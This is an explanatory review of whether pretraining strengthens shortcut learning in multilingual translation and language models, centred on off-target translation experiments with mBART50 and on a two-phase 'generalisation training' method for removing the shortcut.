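# Does pretraining make shortcut behaviour harder to remove from sequence-to-sequence and language models?

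## Shortcuts, pretraining and what it means to remove a behaviour

A neural network learns a task from examples, and usually more than one rule fits them. A shortcut is a rule that fits the training data but fails on the tasks or inputs the model's designers want it to handle. An image classifier that has only seen cows on grass can score well by detecting grass, but it will then miss a cow on a beach.

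Most language and translation models are first pretrained on broad data, then fine-tuned on narrower data. Fine-tuning starts from the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that pretraining produced. Pretraining usually improves performance, but it is less clear whether it also makes shortcuts harder to remove, and the published results conflict. In one set of translation experiments, pretraining raised the share of output in the wrong language from about 36% to about 95%. On a test of logical inference between sentences, however, pretrained models relied on a shortcut less than an unpretrained one did. Some of this disagreement is about facts, and some arises because "remove" covers several different claims.

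### What counts as a shortcut

The term "shortcut learning" comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which used it to group failures that researchers had described under many names. The paper sorts rules by how far they generalise. Some rules fail even on the training data. Overfitted rules work on the training data but fail on new examples from the same source. Shortcuts work on both and fail only when the test data differ systematically from the training data, whereas the intended rule works there too.

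In their toy example, a network has to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three features could separate the two: shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and position. The network learned to use position, and its accuracy fell to chance once the objects moved.

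A test on held-out sentences will show an ordinary error, such as a translator's clumsy choice of word, but it will not expose a shortcut, because the held-out sentences contain the same coincidence as the training examples. For the same reason, collecting more data of the same kind does not reliably help.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) makes a distinction that matters when discussing removal. A spurious correlation is a pattern in the data where a feature irrelevant to the intended task goes along with the right answer, while a shortcut is a model's reliance on that correlation. So the same data can produce one model that takes the shortcut and another that does not. What counts as irrelevant depends on what people want from the model. If the task were to classify birds by habitat, the water behind a duck would be relevant and its plumage spurious.

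(The word has another technical use. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, mean by it a computation that reproduces a step-by-step process in far fewer layers than the process has steps.)

### Pretraining a translator

Translation models are typically sequence-to-sequence models. An encoder reads one sequence, here a sentence in the source language, and a decoder writes another. In *Multilingual Denoising Pre-training for Neural Machine Translation*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2020) introduced a widely used way of pretraining the encoder and decoder together, in a model called mBART. They took text in 25 languages, masked 35% of the words in each passage, shuffled the order of the sentences, and trained the model to restore the original, which is known as denoising pretraining. Training maximises log P(X | g(X)), the log-probability of the original text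 X given the damaged version g(X). Input and output are always in the same language, and most of the output is a copy of words that survived in the input.

Liu and colleagues loaded these weights and fine-tuned them on sentences paired with their translations to make a translator. For some language pairs with little data, pretraining raised BLEU, a score for overlap with a reference translation, by 12 points or more. With more than 25 million sentence pairs, pretraining slightly hurt. They suspected this was because so much fine-tuning "washes out the pre-trained weights completely", but they did not test whether any habits from pretraining remained.

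A multilingual translation model must also be told which language to write. *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) did this with a language tag, an artificial token at the start of the input that names the target language. The rest of the model did not have to change. *Multilingual Translation with Extensible Multilingual Pretraining and Finetuning* (2020) fine-tuned mBART, a pretrained model, into a multilingual translation system. Such systems can attempt zero-shot translation between two languages that never appeared as a pair in training. For example, a model trained on German–English and English–French can attempt German–French.

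### Six languages, ten directions

The central example comes from *On the Shortcut Learning in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024). The basic set-up has six languages: English, German, French, Romanian, Japanese and Chinese. In the English version, English is the centre language, meaning that every training pair has English on one side. Each of the other five languages has a million sentence pairs.

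Six languages allow 30 translation directions. The training data cover the ten into or out of English, leaving 20 between non-English languages. The designers want the model to follow the target-language tag, but it could fit the data equally well by translating all non-English input into English and using the tag only when the input is English.

| Source | Language in the tag | Directions | In training? | Output if the model follows the tag | Output under the shortcut |
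|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | One of the other five | 5 | Yes | The tagged language | The tagged language |
| Not English | English | 5 | Yes | English | English |
| Not English | Another non-English language | 20 | No | The tagged language | English |

The two rules give the same result on every training example but different results in every untrained direction. In training, the tag on a non-English input always names English, so it adds no information beyond the source sentence. The model still needs the tag when the source is English, which explains how it can handle all ten trained directions well while the tag has no effect in the other 20.

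*Improved Zero-shot Neural Machine Translation via Ignoring Spurious Correlations* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) had earlier described the problem in terms of information. Let i be the source language, j the language in the tag and z the output language. Ideally, z depends on j alone. The mutual information I(i; z), which measures how much knowing i reduces uncertainty about z, would then be zero. We can calculate it for the six-language data, assuming equal amounts of text in each direction. The target is English half the time and each of the other five languages a tenth of the time, which gives an uncertainty of about 2.16 bits. Knowing the source reduces this to about 1.16 bits, because a non-English source always has an English target and an English source has five equally likely targets. The mutual information is the difference, exactly one bit, which is the information about whether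 the target is English.

Standard training raises the probability of the reference translations in any way that works, and Gu and colleagues point out that nothing in it stops a model from using that one bit of information. But a model that followed the tag faithfully would show the same one bit on the ten trained directions, because the correlation is in the data. A model that uses the shortcut can be told apart from one that follows the tag only on the untrained directions.

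The resulting failure is translation into the wrong language. Wang and colleagues gave their fine-tuned model a French sentence about the northern lights with a tag for Chinese, and it produced a fluent, roughly accurate sentence in English. They measure this with the off-target ratio, the percentage of translations that come out in the wrong language. When they used two centre languages instead of one, so that a French source could be paired with either English or German, the ratio fell below 1%. This is good evidence that the fixed pairing of source and target caused the failure.

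A supporting example is a training example that reinforces the shortcut because the shortcut gets it right, such as any French–English pair with a tag for English. A counterexample is one that the shortcut gets wrong, such as a French–German pair. The six-language data contain many supporting examples and no counterexamples.

### Three meanings of "harder to remove"

The weakest claim is that, after the same fine-tuning, the shortcut is stronger in a pretrained model than in a from-scratch model, meaning one with the same architecture that starts from random weights and sees only the task data. To test this, one trains both models on the same fine-tuning data and evaluates them on inputs where the shortcut and the intended rule disagree. Liu and colleagues searched for the best architecture for their unpretrained baseline, which is a fair way to find out whether pretraining is worthwhile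 but does not isolate the effect of the starting weights. Wang and colleagues used one architecture for both models. Even with matched architectures, a pretrained model learns the task faster, so the two may be at different stages of learning after the same number of steps, and it helps to compare their whole training curves.

A different claim is that the shortcut survives when the examples supporting it become rare. To test this, the experimenter has to measure reliance on the shortcut at several frequencies of supporting examples, and compare how quickly that reliance drops in models with and without pretraining. A pretrained model may start with greater reliance and lose it just as fast, in which case its shortcut is stronger but no more resistant. Reducing the supporting examples from the start of training tests whether a shortcut forms with little support, while reducing them later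 tests whether an established shortcut persists. Adding counterexamples is a different intervention because it actively penalises the shortcut.

The hardest claim to establish is that the shortcut survives a later training stage or returns after it. The models should rely on the shortcut equally before that stage begins, because otherwise a difference at the end may only reflect a difference at the start. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, offer a usable design, although they studied a capability worth keeping. They mixed varying amounts of music-related text into pretraining, trained every model on that text until it stopped improving, and then fine-tuned them all on chemistry. The models scored almost alike on the music text before the chemistry stage and differed after it. A study of shortcuts would replace the music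 text with data that teaches the unwanted rule. To test whether the rule returns after it has apparently gone, the study would also need to train the models briefly on examples that support it.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. For example, a high off-target ratio after fine-tuning shows that the shortcut is strong, but does not by itself show how hard the shortcut would be to remove.

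### Inherited shortcuts and amplified ones

Pretraining can contribute to a shortcut in two ways. The model may learn the shortcut entirely during pretraining and keep it after fine-tuning. Or it may learn the shortcut from the fine-tuning data, and pretraining may make it learn the shortcut sooner or rely on it more.

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, treat a bias as inherited if it is present in the pretrained model and after fine-tuning, but absent from a model trained from scratch on the new data. In one example, they took an image model that associates round yellow shapes with tennis balls and fine-tuned it on a dataset with no tennis-ball class. Pasting a yellow circle onto an image still skewed its answers, but not those of a model trained from scratch.

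The translation shortcut fails this test, because from-scratch models learn it too. mBART also doesn't start fine-tuning with a rule of writing English for every foreign input. It does tend to copy its input, and copying resembles the shortcut in one respect, which is that the tag doesn't affect the output. So pretraining seems to amplify the shortcut, perhaps through something the model inherits.

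The choice of remedy depends on whether a shortcut was amplified or purely inherited. The developer can remove the fine-tuning examples that support an amplified shortcut. A purely inherited one may have no such examples, in which case the developer has to add data that work against it. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, found that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data could correct inherited biases in their experiments.

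### When is a behaviour gone?

Behavioural removal means that the model's outputs no longer rely on the shortcut. Representational removal also requires the internal features that supported the behaviour to be gone, so that the model does not quickly relearn it. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, show that outputs can change long before the features behind them do.

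Tests of a model's outputs alone cannot show that a behaviour has been removed from its internal representations. One alternative is to retrain the model briefly on the old behaviour and see how fast it returns. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) uses another method for classifiers that have undergone "unlearning", or training meant to make a model forget something. The method copies the features for the forgotten class from the original model into the altered one. If the altered model then recognises the class again, the unlearning had only suppressed that ability.

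Both tests need some care when the behaviour is a translation shortcut. A good translator has to recognise French and be able to write English, so removal should preserve both abilities. It should remove only the rule that the model writes English whenever the input is not English, regardless of the tag. That rule is easy to learn, so fast relearning means little unless it is compared with how fast a model that never had the rule learns it.

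### The competing views

One view is that pretraining strengthens shortcuts, and the main evidence is Wang and colleagues' translation results. Another is that pretraining weakens them, based largely on *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*. In that paper, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) found that pretrained models generalise better from a small number of counterexamples, but lose this advantage when counterexamples become too scarce. A third view is that the effect depends on what the model learned and when. This fits Feng and colleagues' finding that models with nearly equal scores after one stage of training can retain very different amounts after the next.

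## Translation experiments in which pretraining strengthened a shortcut

Wang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that pretraining can strengthen a shortcut. They compared translation models trained from scratch with ones fine-tuned from a pretrained model. Pretraining strengthened the shortcut with every centre language they tried, often by a wide margin. It is less clear how far this result extends beyond the one pretrained model they used, because researchers with other set-ups have found smaller or opposite effects.

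### The design

Wang and colleagues built six versions of the six-language dataset, each centred on a different language, by sampling sentence pairs from a collection mined from the web. Changing the central language tests whether models drift into English because it is English or because they have learned to translate everything into the central language. A model trained on German-centred data should drift into English in the first case and into German in the second.

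On each dataset, Wang and colleagues trained two models with the same vocabulary and the same architecture (12 encoder layers and 12 decoder layers). One started from random weights and the other from mBART50, a 50-language version of mBART. *Multilingual Translation with Extensible Multilingual Pretraining and Finetuning* had created mBART50 by adding tags for 25 more languages to the original model and continuing its denoising pretraining for 300,000 more updates. Both models were trained for 100,000 steps of about 65,000 tokens each. The encoder received the source language's tag and the decoder received the target language's tag, a common arrangement that matters for the results.

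They used Flores for scoring, a test collection with the same sentences in 101 languages, so no translation direction was tested on easier sentences than another. A program called langid identified the language of each output. Each off-target ratio was calculated from roughly 20,000 translations, about a thousand in each of 20 untrained directions.

### Results for each centre language

| Centre language | Off-target ratio, from scratch | Off-target ratio, pretrained | BLEU on trained directions, from scratch → pretrained | BLEU on untrained directions, from scratch → pretrained |
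|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 36.2% | 94.8% | 37.4 → 38.1 | 15.5 → 2.9 |
| German | 8.1% | 95.4% | 30.0 → 30.6 | 24.7 → 2.7 |
| French | 6.8% | 33.6% | 33.5 → 34.2 | 24.2 → 10.5 (see below) |
| Romanian | 23.6% | 72.6% | 30.7 → 31.1 | 19.8 → 9.0 |
| Japanese | 23.5% | 49.7% | 28.8 → 29.8 | 19.0 → 14.7 |
| Chinese | 4.3% | 21.3% | 28.7 → 29.4 | 26.1 → 21.7 |

Nearly all the wrong-language output was in the centre language. The German-centred pretrained model translated into the wrong language 95.4% of the time, and wrongly into German 95.3% of the time, so the models were not simply defaulting to English.

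Pretraining also improved translation in the trained directions by 0.4 to 1.0 BLEU. A developer who tested only those directions would prefer the pretrained model in all six cases and would not see the failure. This is a realistic worry because the mBART50 team evaluated its fine-tuned models on a benchmark it had built, which covers only translation into and out of English.

Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. For the French-centred pretrained model, it reports a BLEU score on untrained directions of 10.5 in one place and 17.9 in another, the latter on the Flores test sentences, although the off-target ratios differ by less than a point. The higher score is more plausible, since the Japanese-centred model reached 14.7 with half its output in the wrong language. The paper also reports average off-target ratios across the six datasets of 13.9% and 59.3%, but its per-language results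 on the test sentences average about 17.4% and 61.6%. The per-language figures seem safer to use, and none of the conclusions here depends on the difference.

Wang and colleagues also trained on two larger English-centred datasets with very unequal amounts of data per language. With 16 languages and 11 million sentence pairs, pretraining raised the off-target ratio from 27.6% to 91.4%, much as in the six-language experiment. With 50 languages and 36 million pairs, it raised the ratio only from 38.3% to 58.6%. The 50-language data are noisy. Earlier work found that in 5.8% of the examples in the parent collection, the "translation" is in the source language. Such examples break the pattern that every foreign sentence maps to English, which might have weakened the shortcut. The 50-language model also had the most fine-tuning, which might have reversed more of the effect of pretraining. Wang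 and colleagues did not test either explanation.

### Why the centre language matters so much

The paper does not explain why pretraining added 87 points to the off-target ratio when German was the centre and only 17 when Chinese was. The ratios without pretraining don't predict this difference. German had one of the lower ratios without pretraining and the highest with it. Japanese had almost three times German's ratio without pretraining, but a far lower ratio than German with it.

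Neither writing system nor language family explains the differences between centre languages well. The two centre languages with non-Latin scripts ended at 49.7% and 21.3%, and French, which uses the Latin script, ended between those two figures at 33.6%. French and Romanian are both Romance languages, but their ratios differ by 39 points.

Changing the centre language also changes which translation directions are tested. With English at the centre, the untrained directions run between German, French, Romanian, Japanese and Chinese. With Chinese at the centre, they run between English and the other four. *Towards a Better Understanding of Variations in Zero-Shot Neural Machine Translation Performance* (Tan and Monz, 2023) examined 1,560 untrained directions and found that translation quality varied widely among them. The best predictor was how well the model translated from English into the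 same target language. Together with quality on the source side, this explained about 61% of the variation, and adding the overlap between the two languages' vocabularies raised the figure to about 80%. This offers only a possible explanation here, because the study predicted translation quality in a model trained from scratch, not the effect of pretraining. The variation between centre languages remains unexplained, since each had only one run and a different set of test directions.

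### What happens when the tag changes

A high off-target ratio shows that the output is in the wrong language, but it is not direct evidence that the model ignores the tag. To check whether it does, Wang and colleagues took French sentences and changed or removed only the tag.

| Tag given with a French sentence | mBART50 before fine-tuning | From-scratch translator | Pretrained translator |
|---|---|---|---|
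| None | French 100% | English 100% | English 100% |
| French | French 100% | French 97%, English 3% | English 100% |
| German | French 100% | German 60%, English 40% | English 100% |
| English | French 100% | English 100% | English 100% |

With no tag, both translators wrote English. The from-scratch model had therefore also learned the shortcut, at least as a default, but a tag could usually override it. In the pretrained translator, the tag had no measurable effect on French input. Even with the French tag, the model wrote English every time, although writing French here amounts to repeating the input, which is close to what mBART50 did throughout pretraining.

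This is good evidence for the shortcut account, in which the tag matters only when the source is English. However, the test covers only one source language, and neither translator was trained on inputs without a tag, so their behaviour on such inputs may be weak evidence of how they behave in ordinary use.

### When the shortcut appears

On the trained directions, the from-scratch model learned which language to write before it learned to translate. Its off-target ratio was close to zero after 400 steps, when its sentences were still nonsense. On the untrained directions, the ratio fell to 20.1% at 600 steps and then rose, and after 20,000 steps it fluctuated. BLEU on the trained directions improved throughout. Wang and colleagues conclude that the shortcut forms late in training.

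The low point at 600 steps is weak support for that conclusion, because the model's printed Chinese "translation" at that step is a single repeated character, so there was no real translation for a shortcut to misdirect. The later samples are more informative. Given the same French sentence and a tag for Chinese, at 10,000 steps the model began in Chinese and switched to English partway through, at 50,000 it wrote entirely in Chinese, and at 100,000 it wrote entirely in English. It had plainly been able to do the task before it stopped. Because the ratio was fluctuating, though, a slightly earlier or later checkpoint might have produced Chinese again.

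Gu and colleagues had seen the same drift in an independent experiment. As training continued, their from-scratch model's Russian-to-Chinese translations went from Chinese, to Chinese mixed with English words, to only English. Their estimate of the mutual information between source language and output language also rose during training as zero-shot quality fell.

With pretraining, the sequence was much shorter:

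- At 100 steps, the model copied the French sentence.
- From 300 to 500 steps, it wrote fluent Chinese, as the tag asked.
- At 600 steps, it broke down. BLEU fell to zero in all directions, and the output was a string of repeated language tags.
- At 700 steps, it wrote English, and it did so in every later sample up to 100,000 steps.

The pretrained model learned the intended behaviour almost at once and lost it a few hundred steps later. The breakdown, at 600 steps, is hard to interpret because the learning rate was still rising, so it might have been an accident of optimisation. Wang and colleagues report that their conclusions about timing also hold for the Romanian-centred data, which makes an accident less likely. They suspect that the model's tendency to copy quickly turned into a tendency to write English, but this idea needs to be examined separately.

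Pretraining seems to have changed the model's final behaviour as well as how fast it learned, so the from-scratch model would probably not have reached the same off-target ratio with more training. By the end of training, the two English-centred models were within 0.7 BLEU of each other on the trained directions, but their off-target ratios were 59 points apart. The from-scratch model's ratio was also fluctuating by then, not climbing steadily. On the larger datasets, Wang and colleagues trained from-scratch models for 200,000 and 300,000 steps with bigger batches, and those models ended with off-target ratios of 27.6% and 38.3%.

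### How far to trust the comparison

Measurement error is a small concern. The langid program has a reported accuracy of 93.7% across 97 languages, but it must be very accurate on these six, because it found off-target ratios of 0.4% or less in models trained with two centre languages. Its mistakes would also be scattered over many languages, whereas almost all the off-target outputs it found were in the centre language. Translation quality was much worse on other measures too. For instance, on a character-level measure of overlap with the reference, the English-centred model's score on untrained directions fell from 33.9 without pretraining to 16.3 with it.

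The lack of repeated runs is a more serious problem, because zero-shot translation is known to be unstable. Wang and colleagues do not report random seeds or variation between runs. Gu and colleagues trained several models from scratch that differed only in details such as batch size and how the weights were initialised. The models did about equally well on the trained directions, but their results on untrained ones ranged from good to complete failure. Comparing a single pair of models could therefore be misleading.

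The rise in the ratio is probably not due to chance. It occurred for all six centre languages, which would happen only one time in 64 if each run were an independent coin toss. The from-scratch figure for English also looks fairly stable. On the test sentences it was 36.8% for the main model, 36.1% for a much smaller one and 35.4% for a small model with unequal amounts of data per language. Run-to-run noise could easily explain some of the differences between centre languages, but probably not the gap between 36% and 95%.

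The exact percentages depend on choices that have little to do with pretraining, such as how the output is produced. Translation models usually keep several candidate sentences and output the one they score highest. *Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation* (Yang, Lee and Tadepalli, 2024) found that raising the number of candidates from 5 to 20 increased the off-target ratio for German to French from 23.1% to 41.4%, with no change to the model. Wrong-language candidates tended to score badly on their first word but well on every word after it, so they ended up with the highest score if the search kept them long enough.

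The off-target ratio also depends on where the tag goes. When Wang and colleagues put only a target tag in the encoder's input and none in the decoder's, the ratio in the English-centric setting fell to 1.8% for the model trained from scratch and 38.0% for the pretrained model. The ratio was still much higher with pretraining, which supports their main claim, but the headline figure of 95% comes from a particular combination of pretrained model and tag format.

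The most important limitation is that the experiment used only one pretrained model, mBART50. The reason was practical, since pretraining the original mBART took two and a half weeks on 256 GPUs. Without a second model pretrained on a different task, though, the experiment cannot show whether the effect comes from pretraining in general, from denoising pretraining in particular, or from some peculiarity of mBART50.

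### Other comparisons

No other published comparison described here repeats this experiment exactly, but several are relevant. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) offer partial support in *LCS*. They fine-tuned the original 25-language mBART on English-centred data, with the same tag arrangement as Wang and colleagues, and 94.9% of its output on untrained directions was in the wrong language. After they removed training pairs whose target side was in the wrong language, the figure was still 87.0%. Their from-scratch models did somewhat better, at 85.9% before this filtering and 71.2% after. This is not a fair test of pretraining, because the from-scratch models were half as deep and had to learn 100 languages instead of six, but it does show that the near-total failure is not confined to mBART50 or to one research group.

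Sun and colleagues also found that the failure depends on how the model receives the instruction. When they added information about the target language to the top layers of the encoder, the pretrained and from-scratch models both wrote in the correct language about 85% to 88% of the time. In from-scratch models, Sun and colleagues traced part of the failure to the decoder-side tag, whose influence faded as the output sentence grew longer.

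Tan and Monz found no collapse. They fine-tuned mBART50 on 66 million English-centred sentence pairs covering 40 other languages, and compared it with a from-scratch model of the same depth and width. On untrained directions the pretrained model scored 6.6 BLEU and the from-scratch model 7.0. Both scores are poor, but the gap between them is far smaller than the fall from 15.5 to 2.9 that Wang and colleagues saw. Tan and Monz suggest that so much fine-tuning data erased the effect of the pretrained weights. That would also fit the smaller effect in Wang and colleagues' 50-language experiment, although their 16-language model had 11 million pairs and still failed almost completely. Tan and Monz put the target tag in the encoder's input, at least for their from-scratch models, which may have helped. They don't give separate off-target ratios for the two models, so the BLEU scores could hide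 a modest difference in the shortcut.

Other experiments point the opposite way. In *Rethinking Zero-shot Neural Machine Translation*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) pretrained a small model on a denoising task before training it on English paired with Arabic, Chinese and Russian. Its average BLEU on untrained directions rose from 19.9 to 31.7. This is the most direct challenge to the idea that denoising pretraining always strengthens the shortcut. Differences in setup might explain the result. The denoising task, as the paper defines it, used only English sentences, the model had six encoder and six decoder layers, and the target tag was in the encoder's input.

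In *Multilingual Speech Translation with Efficient Finetuning of Pretrained Models* (2020), a pretrained speech translation system fine-tuned only on English-centred data beat a from-scratch model on most non-English pairs, even though the from-scratch model had trained on those pairs. The pretrained system would be very unlikely to score that high if most of its output were in English.

Tag placement cannot explain all of the disagreement. Gu and colleagues gave the target tag to the decoder, as Wang and colleagues did, and pretraining still helped. They first trained only the decoder, without source sentences, to write text in the language named by the tag. On United Nations documents in four languages, this raised average BLEU on untrained directions from 15.0 to 30.6. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues repeated the method on data from the same source, the share of output in the correct language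 rose from 57.5% to 91.9%. Pretraining can therefore weaken the same shortcut that it strengthened in mBART50, and the choice of pretraining task is a leading candidate for the cause of this difference.

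## What happened when researchers tried to remove the translation shortcut

Wang and colleagues also tried to remove the shortcut. Wrong-language output nearly disappeared, even in pretrained models, when they ended training with a phase that contained no supporting examples, but the pretrained model hardly improved when they kept one supporting example in a thousand.

### Generalisation training

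Their method, generalisation training, changes the data only in the last part of training. In the six-language experiments it has two phases:

1. For the first 90,000 steps, the model trains on all ten directions, as usual.
2. For the last 10,000 steps, it trains only on translation out of the centre language. With English at the centre, a French–English pair still serves as an English-to-French example, but the model no longer sees French input.

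The learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, rises again over the first 3,000 steps of the second phase. Wang and colleagues intended this to move the model away from the solution it had reached. The total number of steps stays the same, so the method needs no extra computation.

The idea came from Shao and Feng (2022). *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting beyond Continual Learning* found that translation models partly forget earlier examples, even in ordinary training. Shao and Feng measured a trained model's error on each batch from its last pass through the data, and error tended to be lower on batches the model had seen recently. The correlation between a batch's position and its error was −0.64 for an English–Turkish dataset, but only −0.07 for a larger English–German one.

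Wang and colleagues reasoned that a model would also forget the rule of writing English for every foreign input once it stopped seeing examples of it. This went beyond the evidence from Shao and Feng, who had measured memory for individual examples. A rule reinforced by millions of examples might last much longer. *Just Go Parallel* (2025) reports a closer case, in which a language model completely lost its ability to translate after the translated text in its training data ran out.

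Besides forgetting, the method could work by strengthening the tag's influence, which Wang and colleagues expected it to do. In the second phase the source is always English, so the mutual information between source and target language falls from one bit to zero. The tag then has to supply all 2.3 bits needed to pick one of five languages.

However, the second phase contains no counterexamples either, so the model is never penalised for translating French into English when the tag asks for Chinese. Any improvement on French input must be a side effect of what the model learns from English input.

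### Complete removal works, even after pretraining

| Training data | Off-target ratio, from scratch | Off-target ratio, pretrained | BLEU on trained directions, pretrained | BLEU on untrained directions, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-centred | 36.8% → 1.5% | 95.6% → 4.4% | 38.1 → 37.7 | 2.7 → 23.1 |
| German-centred | 8.5% → 0.7% | 95.8% → 2.4% | 30.2 → 29.8 | 2.5 → 27.2 |
| French-centred | 7.0% → 0.8% | 34.4% → 0.7% | 33.6 → 33.3 | 17.9 → 27.1 |
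| Romanian-centred | 24.3% → 0.9% | 73.8% → 0.9% | 30.8 → 30.3 | 8.4 → 25.2 |
| Japanese-centred | 23.4% → 5.1% | 49.2% → 5.3% | 29.3 → 28.9 | 14.3 → 20.9 |
| Chinese-centred | 4.1% → 0.4% | 21.0% → 0.6% | 30.0 → 29.5 | 21.3 → 28.0 |
| 16 languages, English-centred | 27.6% → 1.6% | 91.4% → 2.3% | 35.9 → 35.5 | 3.0 → 22.4 |
| 50 languages, English-centred | 38.3% → 11.4% | 58.6% → 13.4% | 30.0 → 29.9 | 7.0 → 16.7 |

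Each cell compares standard training with generalisation training on the test sentences. The method worked on every dataset, and the pretrained models, which started with much higher figures, ended close to the from-scratch ones. After treatment, the pretrained model translated better than the from-scratch model in the untrained directions on six of the eight datasets, though usually by less than a point. Pretraining had apparently affected which language the model wrote in, rather than its ability to translate between, say, French and Chinese.

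Scores on trained directions fell by at most half a BLEU point, with or without pretraining. Most of the loss was in translation into the centre language, as expected, since the model was no longer trained on it. A second phase of 30,000 steps lowered scores slightly more. When Wang and colleagues tried a from-scratch model with half as many layers on the English-centred data, it lost only 0.2 BLEU, even though *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) found that small models fine-tuned on large datasets forget the most.

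These scores also show that the model still wrote English when the tag specified it. If it had simply learned never to write English, its scores in the five directions into English would have collapsed, and the average over all ten directions would have roughly halved. But when given a foreign sentence with no tag, the models increasingly wrote languages other than English as the second phase went on. So the method seems both to restore the influence of the tag and to weaken the general tendency to write English.

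The 50-language models still had a substantial problem with wrong-language output, most likely because of noisy data. An earlier paper by many of the same researchers, *Understanding and Mitigating the Uncertainty in Zero-Shot Translation* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2022), had identified noise as a separate source of this problem. In the second phase, the collection's untranslated examples are all in English, so they teach the model to write English under, for instance, a French tag. Removing the supporting examples leaves these untranslated ones in place. A smaller from-scratch model trained on the full 100-language collection also ended at 13.3%, compared with 1.8% on the cleaner six-language data.

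The shortcut may have taken longer to disappear after pretraining, though two sentences are very little evidence. Wang and colleagues print both models' Chinese translations of two French sentences at intervals during the second phase. For a sentence about the northern lights, both models had switched from English to Chinese by 2,000 steps. For a sentence about calcium and potassium, the from-scratch model had switched by 4,000 steps. The pretrained model was still writing English with a single Chinese word ("of course") at 8,000 steps and had switched by 10,000. If the second phase had ended at 5,000 steps, pretraining might have looked like a much bigger obstacle.

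### Keeping one supporting example in a thousand

Wang and colleagues also varied how many supporting examples remained in the second phase. The off-target ratio fell as they kept fewer, but with pretraining they report that the problem was "hardly mitigated" even when they kept only 0.1%. They conclude that gradually reducing the supporting examples would not work. However, they tested fixed shares rather than a gradual reduction, and a schedule that eventually reached zero would end the same way as generalisation training.

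The result also suggests that the higher learning rate is not what removes the shortcut. If it were, it should have helped at 0.1% as well, assuming the schedule was the same there.

In the English-centred data, 0.1% is more than it sounds. The data contains five million examples of translation into English, so 0.1% is about 5,000 sentence pairs, or 1,000 for each language. If examples were drawn in proportion to their number, and sentences averaged 30 tokens (a guess), each step would have covered some 2,000 sentences, including about two that supported the shortcut. That comes to some 20,000 supporting examples over the whole phase.

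The true number could be much higher, because the paper does not state how often the model sampled these examples. Multilingual systems often oversample small directions using a "temperature" T, which makes the chance of drawing from a direction with n examples proportional to n^(1/T). Here each direction into English has 1,000 examples and each direction out of English has a million:

| Temperature | Share of training examples that support the shortcut |
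|---|---|
| 1 (proportional sampling) | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 1% |
| 5 | 20% |

These temperatures are realistic. *Beyond Vanilla Fine-Tuning* (2025) used 1.5 to fine-tune the same pretrained model, mBART50, and *How Far can 100 Samples Go?* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) used 5 for a large translator trained from scratch. In standard training on the six-language data, temperature makes no difference because all directions are the same size, so Wang and colleagues would have had little reason to mention it. But temperature is the most important detail missing from their paper, because if the training code oversampled small directions by default, the 0.1% experiment would have been a far weaker intervention than it appears.

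Sampling would not by itself explain why the pretrained model responded less than the from-scratch one, since both presumably saw the same mixture.

### Why so few examples might be enough

Wang and colleagues suggest that a few supporting examples may be enough to "recall" the shortcut because it is more deeply learned after pretraining. They do not test this explanation, and at least three others also fit the result.

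Pretrained models are generally good at retaining what they have learned, whether or not it is a shortcut. *An Empirical Investigation of the Role of Pre-training in Lifelong Learning* (2021) found that they forget significantly less than randomly initialised models when they learn a series of tasks. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) studied robot-control models that learned ten tasks in sequence while rehearsing a small sample of data from earlier tasks. When the sample was 2% of the old data, pretrained models lost about 0.1 to 0.2 in success rate on earlier tasks (on a scale from 0 to 1), while smaller from-scratch models lost 0.4 to 0.5. Pretraining also helped when the models compared had the same architecture, and it helped more as the sample shrank.

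At 0.2%, though, all the robot models forgot nearly everything. This doesn't necessarily count against the explanation, because the percentages are not really comparable. In the robot experiments, 0.2% meant ten recorded moments per task, whereas 0.1% of the translation data is a thousand sentence pairs per language.

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, give a sense of how much protection to expect from so little old data. They fine-tuned language models on new text mixed with a share p of their original training data, and measured how much worse the models became at predicting the original data. Forgetting depended on the term

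A · D^β / ((1 + B·p) · N)^α,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of new text, and the other letters are constants fitted separately for each kind of text. With their constants for scientific papers, a 1% share of old data shrinks this term by about three quarters, and a 0.1% share by about a quarter. For European Parliament proceedings, 0.1% shrinks it by about half. On this evidence 0.1% gives real but partial protection. That makes a nearly unchanged shortcut somewhat surprising under proportional sampling, and much less so if the true share was 1% or more.

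Alternatively, the pretrained model may start to lose the shortcut but keep relearning it, because pretrained models need very few examples to pick up a task. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Translate*, found that 32 sentence pairs were enough to turn a pretrained language model into a competent translator in 11 directions. When they fine-tuned it only on translation into English, it translated much less well out of English, apparently because it had learned the task as writing English. They did not compare it with a from-scratch model. A few examples can also move a translator away from the shortcut, even without pretraining. Wu, Tan and colleagues cut the off-target ratio of a from-scratch model from 51.8% to 1.9% by fine-tuning it on one sentence translated into all eight of its languages.

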